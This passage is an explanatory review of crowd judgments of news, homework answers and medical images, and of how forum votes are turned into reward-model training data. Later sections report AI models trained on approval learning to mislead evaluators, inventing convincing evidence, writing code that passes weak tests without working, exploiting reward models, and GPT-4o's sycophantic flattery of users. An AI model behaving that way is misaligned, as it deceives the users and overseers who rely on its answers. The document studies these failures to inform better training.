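Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got a less favourable result in *Moderating with the Mob*. They collected 12,883 lay ratings of 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. In *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), the researchers report that ordinary groups matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, and groups with high political knowledge matched it 64% of the time. A single fact-checker matched the others' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. The stories all came from low-quality sources, and most were too new to have a published fact-check, whereas many of the articles that Allen and colleagues used were months or years old.

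*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) used 368 articles from both projects and varied what lay people did before rating them. One group only opened the article, a second also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and a third reviewed links the second group had submitted. Four journalists, who also searched for evidence, rated the same articles. The researchers then calculated how many lay people were needed to predict a journalist's ratings as accurately as one, two or three other journalists could.

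| What lay people did | To match one journalist | To match two | To match three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the article | 8 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Searched for evidence | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Reviewed other people's links | 4 | 14 | More than 54 |

Searching may not explain the whole improvement. Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification task, compared with 41% of those who just opened the article, so the searchers who remained may have been more careful or capable.

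Resnick and colleagues describe each rating as the truth plus an error shared by the whole group and an error specific to the individual. Averaging removes only the individual error. The ratings of two randomly chosen searchers had a correlation of 0.47, while the averages of two groups of 18 searchers had a correlation of 0.94. The average of 18 searchers had a correlation of 0.74 with a single journalist, and adding more similar people would raise this to at most about 0.76. A panel that always gave the journalists' consensus would reach about 0.81, the square root of the 0.65 correlation between two journalists. The remaining gap comes from errors that lay people share or from differences in how they and journalists see the news.

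Shared errors may also explain why reviewing links worked less well in large groups. Individually, people who reviewed links did about as well as people who searched, but those who had all seen the same few links were more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Homework answers and stated criteria

These studies were about news, but a smaller one looked at answers to questions. In *Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A*, Frens, Walker and Hsieh (2018) paid Mechanical Turk workers to give one to five stars to 273 answers from Brainly, a site where students help each other with homework. Some workers had no guidance. Others saw three criteria: whether an answer was *appropriate* (relevant, correct and complete), *understandable* and *generalizable* (usable by a student to solve similar problems).

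Frens and colleagues rated 50 of the answers themselves as the "experts". The crowdworkers' ratings, averaged over three people, correlated at 0.62 with theirs. With only 50 answers, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.77. The researchers had also written the criteria, so the result shows that crowdworkers applied them roughly as intended, not that they would agree with independent mathematicians or historians. The researchers give no separate correlation for correctness. Many crowdworkers had probably studied the same subjects at school, which makes them less clearly lay raters than patients judging a diagnosis.

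Crowdworkers who gave one overall rating gave lower ratings when they saw the criteria, averaging 3.78 stars compared with 3.98 without them. The researchers didn't compare their own ratings with those given without criteria, so it is unclear whether the criteria made crowdworkers more accurate. Even with criteria, crowdworkers rated answers as more generalizable than the researchers did (3.39 against 2.88).

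Ratings from Brainly's own users correlated at only 0.23 with those of crowdworkers who saw no criteria. One reason may be that 87% of the users' ratings were five stars, which leaves little variation to compare. Another may be that users wanted different things. In interviews, answer writers said that some askers just wanted the solution and disliked long explanations. An answer of "x = 4" might satisfy such an asker, but it would do badly if judged by whether the student could solve the next equation.

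### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Averaging can't help when most people share a mistake and only a minority know better. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking people to give their own answer and predict what percentage of others will give each answer. The researchers then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the *surprisingly popular* answer.

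One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Suppose 60% of people say yes, but 90% would if Philadelphia really were the capital. Suppose also that people know both percentages and, before considering their own opinion, think Philadelphia is equally likely to be the capital or not.

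1. People who think the answer is yes treat their own opinion as evidence. Yes votes are more common if Philadelphia is the capital, so they should be 60% confident that it is (0.9/(0.9 + 0.6)).
2. They predict that 78% of people will say yes (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%).
3. People who think the answer is no should give only a 20% chance that Philadelphia is the capital (0.1/(0.1 + 0.4)), and predict that 66% will say yes.
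4. The average prediction is about 73% (0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%).
5. Only 60% actually say yes. No gets 40% of the votes, although people predicted 27%, so the method chooses no.

Everyone's prediction lies between 60% and 90%, so the average prediction must be higher than the actual 60%. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes, more than anyone predicted, so the method would correctly choose yes.

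Giving more weight to confident voters does not reliably solve the problem. When Prelec and colleagues asked people about Philadelphia, those who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident. The researchers also proved that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

They tested their method on 490 yes-or-no judgments, including whether skin lesions were malignant and whether artworks were worth more than $30,000. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The capitals questions asked whether each state's largest city was its capital, so they included many misleading cases like Philadelphia, where the method can improve most on majority voting. Dermatologists judged the skin lesions, so that part of the experiment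 shows a way to combine experts' opinions, not that lay people can replace experts.

### Where the method fails

The guarantee holds only if an answer gets more votes when it is true than it would if it were false. People must also answer honestly, form their opinions independently and have a reasonable idea of how others would vote if the answer were true and if it were false. The method needs a large group, and it can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have, so it can't make up for facts that a post leaves out.

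Poor predictions can make the method reject a correct majority. Suppose 90% of people correctly say that a vaccine doesn't cause autism, but on average they predict that 95% will say so. The false answer gets 10% of the votes, twice what people predicted, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer. The method could therefore select a fringe belief just because it is more common than people realise.

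*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) provides a more realistic test by comparing the method with majority voting on forecasts of American football games, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball games.

| Group and subject | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| All students, football | 53.9% | 51.4% |
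| Students with the best quiz scores, football | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| All participants, elections | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Participants with the best quiz scores, elections | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Self-described experts, elections | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Mostly basketball fans from Reddit, basketball | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method did slightly better than majority voting among people who had shown their knowledge in a quiz, but worse among those who merely described themselves as extremely knowledgeable about politics. The differences are small, some only a few games or races, but they suggest caution about anonymous forum users' claims to expertise.

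A site using the method on a thread would have to handle more than two answers. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, asked 720 people to compare sets of four countries, films or paintings, for example by population or price. People predicted which option others would choose most often, or how others would rank the options, instead of predicting percentages. Combining votes with these simpler predictions worked better than the usual ways of counting votes alone. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) extends the approach to people who rank only some of the options, and mentions Reddit and Quora as places where groups try to find the best answer. Such a site would need to hide scores until people had made their predictions, so that they couldn't copy the current result.

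### What these designs change

None of these groups voted as readers do on Reddit or Stack Overflow. Researchers usually decided who judged what, asked everyone the same question and collected the answers separately. This removes most of the effects of timing and position, and makes it harder for supporters of one answer to organise a voting campaign. It also prevents people from voting to say thank you or reward a joke.

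Asking people about accuracy may itself make a difference. Resnick and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompting people to think about accuracy improved the accuracy of the articles they intended to share.

| Change | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | People who searched for themselves and people who reviewed shared links | 16 searchers matched three journalists, but 54 link reviewers did not |
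| Stated criteria | Overall ratings with and without criteria | Ratings fell by 0.2 stars, with no test of whether they became more accurate |
| Political balance | Balanced groups of 26 and groups of 26 Democrats | No significant difference in agreement with fact-checkers |
| Selecting knowledgeable raters | Groups of 26 with high political knowledge and balanced groups with mixed knowledge | No significant difference, but the knowledgeable groups could be about half as large for the same agreement |

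Political balance may matter more for trust than for accuracy, since people might reject the verdict of a group drawn from only one party. It improves accuracy most when the two sides make opposite mistakes. If supporters of both parties believe that antibiotics cure colds, a politically balanced health panel would do little to correct that belief. A panel on rent disputes might need equal numbers of landlords and tenants rather than equal numbers from each party.

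Crowds can label medical images more accurately when people who have been right before are given more weight. According to *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, a simple vote among users of an image-labelling app was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a single dermatologist. Choosing the users who had done best on training images and giving their votes more weight added three to four percentage points. A panel of several dermatologists might have done better than one, so the result doesn't show that the app's users matched the best experts can do.

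This kind of weighting requires questions with known answers. Kawase and colleagues tried an alternative that looks for people who agree with each other unusually often. It worked very well on their medical quiz but not on every subject. On a quiz about English, a vote among the supposed experts was right on only 40% of the questions, compared with 47% for a vote among everyone. A different rule, which started with the two people it ranked as most reliable and added others only when those two disagreed, got 73%. A site that didn't know the correct answers couldn't tell which rule to use.

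A site could give people who offer diagnoses a track record by asking them about old cases that experts have already settled. However, someone who is good at recognising eczema in photographs might be no better than anyone else at judging advice about chest pain.

### From news claims to personal advice

Fact-checkers' expertise is unusual because much of it is knowing how to look things up. In earlier research that Resnick and colleagues cite, journalists checked what other sources said about an article, while students and even history professors relied more on the article itself and judged it less well. Two 75-minute lessons improved the students' searches. Dermatology takes far longer to learn, so a result that holds for fact-checkers may not hold for doctors.

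Some claims in advice are much like news claims. Lay people could probably check whether antibiotics cure colds, or how long landlords in a given state have to return a deposit. Asking each person to find a source might improve their judgment, as it did for news. But a search won't show whether a particular mole is cancerous or whether a tenant's lease contains an unusual clause.

Even general health claims can be difficult for groups to judge. In the 2025 study *Evaluating the quality of online fertility nutrition claims*, 80 people, nearly half of them researchers or health professionals, rated 40 claims about diet and fertility. An expert panel found no evidence for 17 of the claims, but the raters marked only two of those as unlikely to be true. This may overstate the gap, because a claim got that label only if at least three-quarters of the raters gave it a very low rating. Unsure raters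 would have chosen the middle of the scale, which is reasonable for an untested claim. Still, the group's ratings would have given readers a clear warning about very few of the unsupported claims.

Judging the medical images is closer to diagnosing an individual patient, and the app's users did it well. But everyone judged the same image, and the researchers could check users' past labels against known answers. A doctor who sees a patient in person can also feel a lump, ask how quickly it has grown and order a biopsy.

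*Crowdsourcing Diagnosis for Patients With Undiagnosed Illnesses* describes CrowdMed, a website that tries to supply some of these missing facts. Patients answer many medical questions and upload test results, and anyone can sign up to suggest a diagnosis. Participants can discuss the case with the patient and learn about new test results, and the site ranks the diagnoses partly by how participants bet on them. But participants can also see each other's suggestions throughout, so one persuasive mistake could influence everyone who reads it. A site could get both shared information and independent diagnoses by letting people question the patient together, then asking each person for a diagnosis before showing them anyone else's.

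## What models learn from votes

Developers who train models on votes usually get the data after readers have voted, so it is too late to hide the scores or ask readers to judge answers independently. Developers can still choose which score differences count as a preference, and two reasonable rules can produce opposite labels from the same thread.

### From scores to labels

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, turned Stack Exchange votes into labels at the AI company Anthropic. They gave each answer a value:

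value = log₂(1 + score), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative score got a value of −1. The researchers then picked two answers with different values from each question and labelled the one with the higher value as preferred. This gave them 5.8 million pairs for training.

Suppose that, in the example thread from the first section, the asker accepted B, the answer that experts rated highest.

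| Answer | Score | log₂(1 + score) | Rounded | Accepted | Value | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5.36 | 5 | No | 5 | 3 |
| B | 12 | 3.70 | 4 | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 3.32 | 3 | No | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1.58 | 2 | No | 2 | 1 |

A and B have the same value, so they can't form a preference pair. Without B's extra point for acceptance, A would have ranked above B and the label would have been wrong. One error remains, because A still ranks above C.

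Because of the logarithm, each extra vote counts for less as the score rises. Answers with scores of 22 and 44 both get a value of 5, and acceptance adds about as much as doubling the votes. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule, counting acceptance as one extra upvote and forming pairs from any two answers with different totals. If an accepted answer has a score of 12 and an unaccepted answer has 20, Askell and colleagues' rule ranks the accepted answer higher (5 against 4), while the WorldPM rule ranks it lower (13 against 20).

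Askell and colleagues also made 1.1 million pairs of comments from about 50 subreddits that they believed had the best data. These included r/SkincareAddiction and r/relationship_advice, whose top comments other researchers later audited. In each Reddit pair, they labeled the comment with more upvotes as the better one.

The researchers first trained the model on all these pairs, then on smaller sets of more carefully labelled examples. The first stage helped most when the second had few examples. It also worked better when the model learned to sort answers into good and bad than when it learned to rank them. With 500 examples in the second stage, the difference was about five percentage points. The researchers suspect that the model often has to unlearn the detailed ranking it learned from votes.

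### What a reward model's accuracy measures

The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset reduces the advantage of early comments by keeping a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. If A had been the first answer in the example thread, this rule would have dropped all three pairs that include A, including both errors. But the rule also drops every pair in which the best answer came first and had the higher score.

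The 385,000 pairs come from 18 subreddits, which cover subjects from baking to philosophy. About 23,300 pairs come from r/legaladvice and 7,200 from r/AskDocs. The dataset's makers warn not only about factual accuracy and herding but also that Reddit users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. They also say the data is not meant for teaching models to avoid harm, so a developer who used the r/AskDocs pairs to make medical advice safer would be ignoring that warning.

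Reward models trained on the dataset correctly predict which comment voters preferred in 72% to 73% of new pairs overall, and in 65% to 80% of pairs in individual subreddits. They do poorly in subreddits unrelated to the ones they were trained on. A model could get 80% in r/legaladvice by learning which comments readers of legal threads like, whether or not the law supports them.

Suppose voters prefer the more correct comment in 60% of pairs, and a reward model predicts their choice 73% of the time. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to correctness, it will pick the more correct comment in only about 55% of pairs (0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.4).

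A reward model can also be more accurate than the votes it learned from, because random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of pairs. A shared preference for confident answers does not cancel out, and a model that predicted the votes better would reproduce that bias more closely. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers ultimately care about how well the trained language model behaves.

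Researchers are still building reward models from Reddit votes. *KARMA* (2026) uses about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. Its stated aim is to model how well a comment does in a conversation compared with other replies, which describes what votes record more accurately than "helpfulness" or "quality" does.

### Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora compared

WorldPM provides the most direct evidence on whether models learn to recognise correct answers when trained on votes from different communities. Wang and colleagues trained the same language model on 800,000 preference pairs from each of three sites, then tested it on pairs of answers from elsewhere.

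Two of the tests come from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues. In one, the reward model has to predict which of two answers a user preferred on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. In the other, it has to pick the correct answer to questions about maths, science, code and other subjects where researchers can check the result. Always choosing the longer answer matches people's preferences about 60% of the time on a difficult part of the first test, but it finds the correct answer only 46% of the time on the second, which is worse than guessing.

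| Source of the votes | Matches users' preferences | Picks the correct answer | Mixed test of facts, code, maths and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, all sites | 62.8% | 62.1% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, maths only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 75.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 60.7% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 60.9% |

Stack Exchange votes gave the best results on every test, but their lead in picking correct answers was only 2.7 points over Reddit and 4.4 over Quora. All three sites' votes scored above the 50% expected from guessing, so they seem to carry a little information about correctness.

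The theory suggests that votes on code and maths should carry more of this information than votes on subjects where readers can't check the answers. Wang and colleagues found almost no difference. Models trained on Stack Overflow, on the maths site or on the remaining 170 or so Stack Exchange sites picked the correct answer 63%, 62% and 62% of the time. But the test was the same for all of them, and it largely covered maths, code and exam questions. A model trained on votes about parenting may have learned to prefer careful reasoning. That would help it with maths, but it wouldn't show that those voters knew which parenting advice was right. None of the tests involved judging advice to a particular patient or tenant.

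A wide margin of votes didn't help much either. The model picked the correct answer 59.4% of the time when trained on pairs whose scores differed by one or two points, and 60.5% of the time when trained on pairs that differed by 11 or more. The Stanford team found that training only on Reddit pairs with a large gap improved the prediction of votes. Predicting votes and recognising correct answers are different tasks, so both findings could be right.

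### Pairs that taught the wrong lesson

Wang and colleagues also scored Stack Exchange and Quora pairs with an existing reward model and removed those where its ranking differed from the voters'. This raised the share of correct picks from 57.7% to 62.9% with Quora data and from 62.1% to 64.1% with Stack Exchange data. Filtered Quora data did slightly better than unfiltered Stack Exchange data, so Quora votes seem to contain a similar signal mixed with more misleading labels.

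The researchers then trained models only on Stack Exchange pairs that the filter would have removed. These models picked the correct answer 35% or 36% of the time, so they had learned to prefer wrong answers. Voters in those threads seem to have favoured qualities usually associated with wrong answers, at least on the subjects in the test. When the researchers trained models on all the pairs, the other pairs outweighed the ones from these threads.

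The researchers don't recommend filtering because, they argue, it teaches the new model to copy the old one's preferences, and votes that seem contradictory may reflect what people really want. This objection is reasonable when the aim is to model preferences, but weaker when it is to recognise correct answers, because filtering improved scores on the test, which has known answers.

### What more votes can teach

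In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), didn't improve on any of six tests with correct answers. The middle model, with seven billion, improved on two but got worse on some of the harder tests. The largest, with 72 billion, improved on all six as it trained on more votes.

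One possible explanation is that votes mostly teach a model to apply what it has already learned. Larger language models learn more maths and science before they are trained on votes. A few million upvotes may be enough to teach such a model that people on Stack Exchange tend to prefer correct answers, and it can then use its earlier training to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If so, the quality of a reward model depends on that earlier training as well as on the quality of the votes, and a model might learn to recognise good answers even in subjects where individual voters often can't.

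The models also came to rely less on length as they trained. Early on, they predicted the votes correctly in 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of pairs where voters preferred the shorter one. With more training, they got better at predicting votes for shorter answers without getting worse at predicting votes for longer ones.

Training on more votes did not improve the models' predictions of subjective preferences, such as those of Chatbot Arena users. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because those users care about length and formatting, while the models were becoming less sensitive to both. In one case, someone asked whether a + c must divide b + d if a divides b and c divides d. It need not, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. A Chatbot Arena user preferred an answer that claimed to prove the false statement. WorldPM,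 trained on a different crowd's votes, gave that answer −1.84 and the correct one 0.76, which implies a 93% chance that voters would prefer the correct one.

Like Askell and colleagues, the researchers found votes useful as a first stage of training. When they trained the largest model on 7,000 pairs labelled by trained people, starting with WorldPM raised the share of correct picks on maths questions from 70% to 77%. When the second stage used 800,000 pairs, the improvement was smaller, from 79% to 83%.

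### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have a language model write *n* answers to a question and keep the one with the highest predicted score. This is called *best-of-n sampling*. How much it improves correctness depends mainly on *r*, the correlation between predicted score and correctness among those answers.

Suppose that both quantities are jointly normal, meaning roughly that each follows a bell curve and that they have a straight-line relationship. If we measure both in standard deviations from their means, then

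correctness = r × predicted score + remainder

where the remainder has a mean of zero and is independent of the predicted score. Choosing the answer with the highest score therefore doesn't change the average remainder, and

expected correctness of the chosen answer = r × m(n)

Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 draws it is about 1.77.

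| Answers to choose from | m(n) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 | r = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.28 | −0.57 |

With 16 answers and a correlation of 0.5 between approval and correctness, the chosen answer is on average 0.88 standard deviations more correct than a typical one. An answer at that level is better than 81% of the model's answers. With a correlation of 0.1, the gain is only 0.18, which makes the answer better than 57%. If the correlation is −0.2, perhaps because readers prefer reassurance to a worrying diagnosis, the chosen answer is on average less correct than a typical one, and choosing from more answers makes it worse.

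When the correlation is weak, a developer also has to generate many more answers to get the same improvement. At r = 0.1, it would take 256 answers to match the improvement from two answers at r = 0.5.

The correlation between votes and correctness has to be measured among answers to the same question, for the reasons given in the first section, and on the kind of answers that the language model writes. Votes might correlate well with correctness on Stack Overflow because many wrong answers there are also careless, but a modern language model's wrong answers are usually as tidy as its right ones.

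### Why strong optimisation can do worse

The formula assumes that the highest scores follow the same straight-line relationship as ordinary ones, which may not be true. For example, a two-paragraph answer may be more correct than a one-line answer, but a reward model that has learned to favor length will also give a high score to ten pages of padding.

Rare answers can cause a larger problem. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but contains a trick, such as an invented citation, that gives it an extremely high predicted score. A researcher who measured the correlation on 300 answers would probably not see one. Someone choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers would encounter one less than 2% of the time, but someone choosing from 1,000 would encounter one 63% of the time and pick it whenever it appeared.

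In reinforcement learning, a developer repeatedly adjusts the language model to raise its reward, so once the model produces a trick that earns a high reward, training makes the trick more common. The model may end up writing answers unlike any that voters saw, where the reward model's predictions are least reliable. Frick and colleagues found signs of this when they trained one language model with each of nine reward models. A reward model's results on its weaker categories of question predicted the outcome of training better than its average did, and the researchers suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

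In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers to predict which answer voters preferred. It was right 70% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with answer length. When they used it to train a language model, the model's average answer grew from 203 to 257 tokens (words or parts of words).

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 59% of the time, compared with 58% with the reward model trained on votes. These judges therefore detected no benefit from the votes beyond that of longer answers. But the judges were language models, which may themselves favour length. About half of the increase in predicted score also came from something other than length,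 so the model had learned more from the votes than the judges' preferences suggest.

Larger reward models trained on more data may be less vulnerable to this problem. When Wang and colleagues used WorldPM to choose the best of 256 answers, the chosen answers became shorter as the model was trained on more votes.

### More convincing without being more correct

Some changes are harder to see than padding. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval, makes the model's errors harder to notice.

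In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena preferences and another with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. People in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests to check programs, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

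The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question about a passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
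|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 41% before, 48% after | 47% before, 70% after |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 43% before, 59% after | 41% before, 65% after |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31% before, 46% after | 30% before, 48% after |

The models' correctness hardly changed. In the second row, people ended up doing worse than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares errors on the same questions.

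People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not simply become lazier. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all the tests that people wrote, and its code was harder to read. In one case, its program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program, yet only the trained model's program fooled the evaluator. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

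The researchers also trained models on whether the answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning itself.

These models were small by current standards, and time pressure made the reading task very difficult for the evaluators. With more time, they might have caught many of the errors. But Wen and colleagues asked them directly whether each answer was correct and paid them more for being right, so they had more reason to check answers than forum readers do when they upvote.

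### Thumbs-up feedback and GPT-4o

Approval can also mislead a developer with many other safeguards, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

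The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought these ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But it believed that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

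OpenAI relied on approval again when it tested the result. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. It later called this decision "the wrong call". A model trained to please users will tend to do well in a test of whether it pleases them, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

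The episode is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. Thumbs-up feedback also differs from forum votes, because users give it privately and often on answers about their own lives. Flattery may therefore work better on them than on forum readers voting on replies to strangers.

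### Automatic checks

Developers can avoid much of this by rewarding correctness directly when a computer can check the answer. Wang and colleagues note that maths and coding now have highly accurate rewards based on rules, such as whether a solution gives the right number or a program passes its tests. Lambert adds that developers can build preference pairs this way, by labelling a correct solution as better than an incorrect one. These labels require no human votes, and each extra one costs almost nothing.

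Researchers are extending these checks to other subjects. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for making factual connections that a large collection of texts supports and penalises it for making unsupported ones. Across six models, accuracy on 14,267 factual questions rose by an average of about eight percentage points. The gain was 12 points for questions about the most popular subjects and five to eight points for the rest.

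This could work for claims such as which drug belongs to which class. It would be less reliable for popular myths, because texts that repeat a myth would seem to support it. It also can't determine whether a particular patient should take a given drug.

An automatic check catches only the faults it tests for. In Wen and colleagues' study, the model learned to pass two simple tests without solving the problem. Similarly, a program that accepts any certificate would pass a test of whether it connects to the server. A developer who wanted secure code would have to write tests that simulate attacks on the connection, and would need security experts to think of the attacks.

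### Separate rewards for correctness and style

Votes combine an answer's correctness, clarity and tone in a single number, but developers can train a model to recognise some of these qualities separately. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) started with votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange posts and added pairs of answers that each taught one quality. To teach truthfulness, they had ChatGPT replace the claims in a well-sourced answer with false but believable ones, then write these up as fluent prose. The two answers were similar in style, so the reward model had to learn from the difference in their claims.

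Rosset and colleagues tested their reward models on comparisons of answers to general questions. The model trained only on votes agreed with human raters 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the raters 57% of the time. Adding the other pairs raised the model's agreement to 58%, and a larger model reached 61%, a modest improvement. They did not train a language model with the rewards.

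*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) trains a reward model directly on labels for the correctness of each sentence. People had labelled 87% of the answers in its data as correct, so a model that approved every answer would have been right 87% of the time. The researchers therefore tested whether their model could find the worst answer to each question. Overall accuracy would be similarly misleading for medical advice if most answers were safe and a few were dangerous.

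Developers who keep the rewards separate must still decide how to combine them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns about adding a reward for format to a reward for correctness. If the problems are too hard for the model but the format is easy, the model learns to produce neat, confident answers that are wrong. The total reward rises, and a developer who looks only at the total may think the training is working.

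A developer could give points for style only to correct answers. This would remove the reward for a well-presented mistake. But a model that couldn't solve any of the problems would get no reward to learn from, so the developer would have to start with easier ones. In medicine or law, the developer would also need a reliable way to decide which answers are correct, which usually means asking experts.

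### Expert rubrics and experts who disagree

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for grading an answer. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might include whether the answer tells the person to call an ambulance and whether it asks how long the pain has lasted. HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, uses rubrics to grade models' answers to health questions. Developers can also use a rubric in training, by having a language model check which criteria each answer meets and turning the result into a reward.

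Rubrics use experts' time more efficiently than comparisons of every pair of answers do. Physicians write or approve the criteria once, and a grading model can then apply them to any number of answers. An answer also gets no credit for sounding kind or confident unless the rubric includes those qualities.

Votes are still much cheaper. Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at about $500,000 and says that developers often throw out much of the first batches. If a physician's time costs $100 an hour and comparing two answers properly takes 15 minutes, that budget buys 20,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues got 15 million pairs from votes that Stack Exchange users had already cast. Askell and colleagues used votes for a first stage of training and other human feedback for a second. Using expert judgments in the second stage could save money without giving voters the final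 say.

Experts also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical language models, uses 29,511 HealthBench judgments, each made independently by two to five physicians. It compares each physician's verdicts with the others' using macro F1, which measures agreement on both "met" and "not met". Perfect agreement would score 1, and guessing with the right proportions would score about 0.5. The physicians scored 0.672, only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, even on narrow yes-or-no questions.

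A grading model, Google's Gemma 4, scored 0.698 against the same physicians, so it predicted a physician's verdict about as well as another physician did. This makes automatic grading practical, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

The choice of grader also affects the results. *MeditronFO* compares its own grades for one OpenAI model with those OpenAI published. Its grader scored the model 6.4 points lower on criteria that several physicians agreed on, but higher on the full test, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the difference. If developers train a model on such grades, it may learn to satisfy the grader in ways a physician would reject, just as a model can learn to exploit a reward model based on votes.

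Developers could reduce disagreement by keeping only the criteria on which nearly all physicians give the same verdict. This would make the rewards more reliable, but the model would get no guidance on difficult cases. Developers could instead give partial credit, so that a criterion that three out of five physicians consider met is worth 0.6 of a point. The score would then reflect the division among experts, but it wouldn't distinguish a real difference of opinion from a case where one specialist understands the criterion and four generalists don't. To tell those apart, developers would have to record why the physicians disagreed as well as how they voted.
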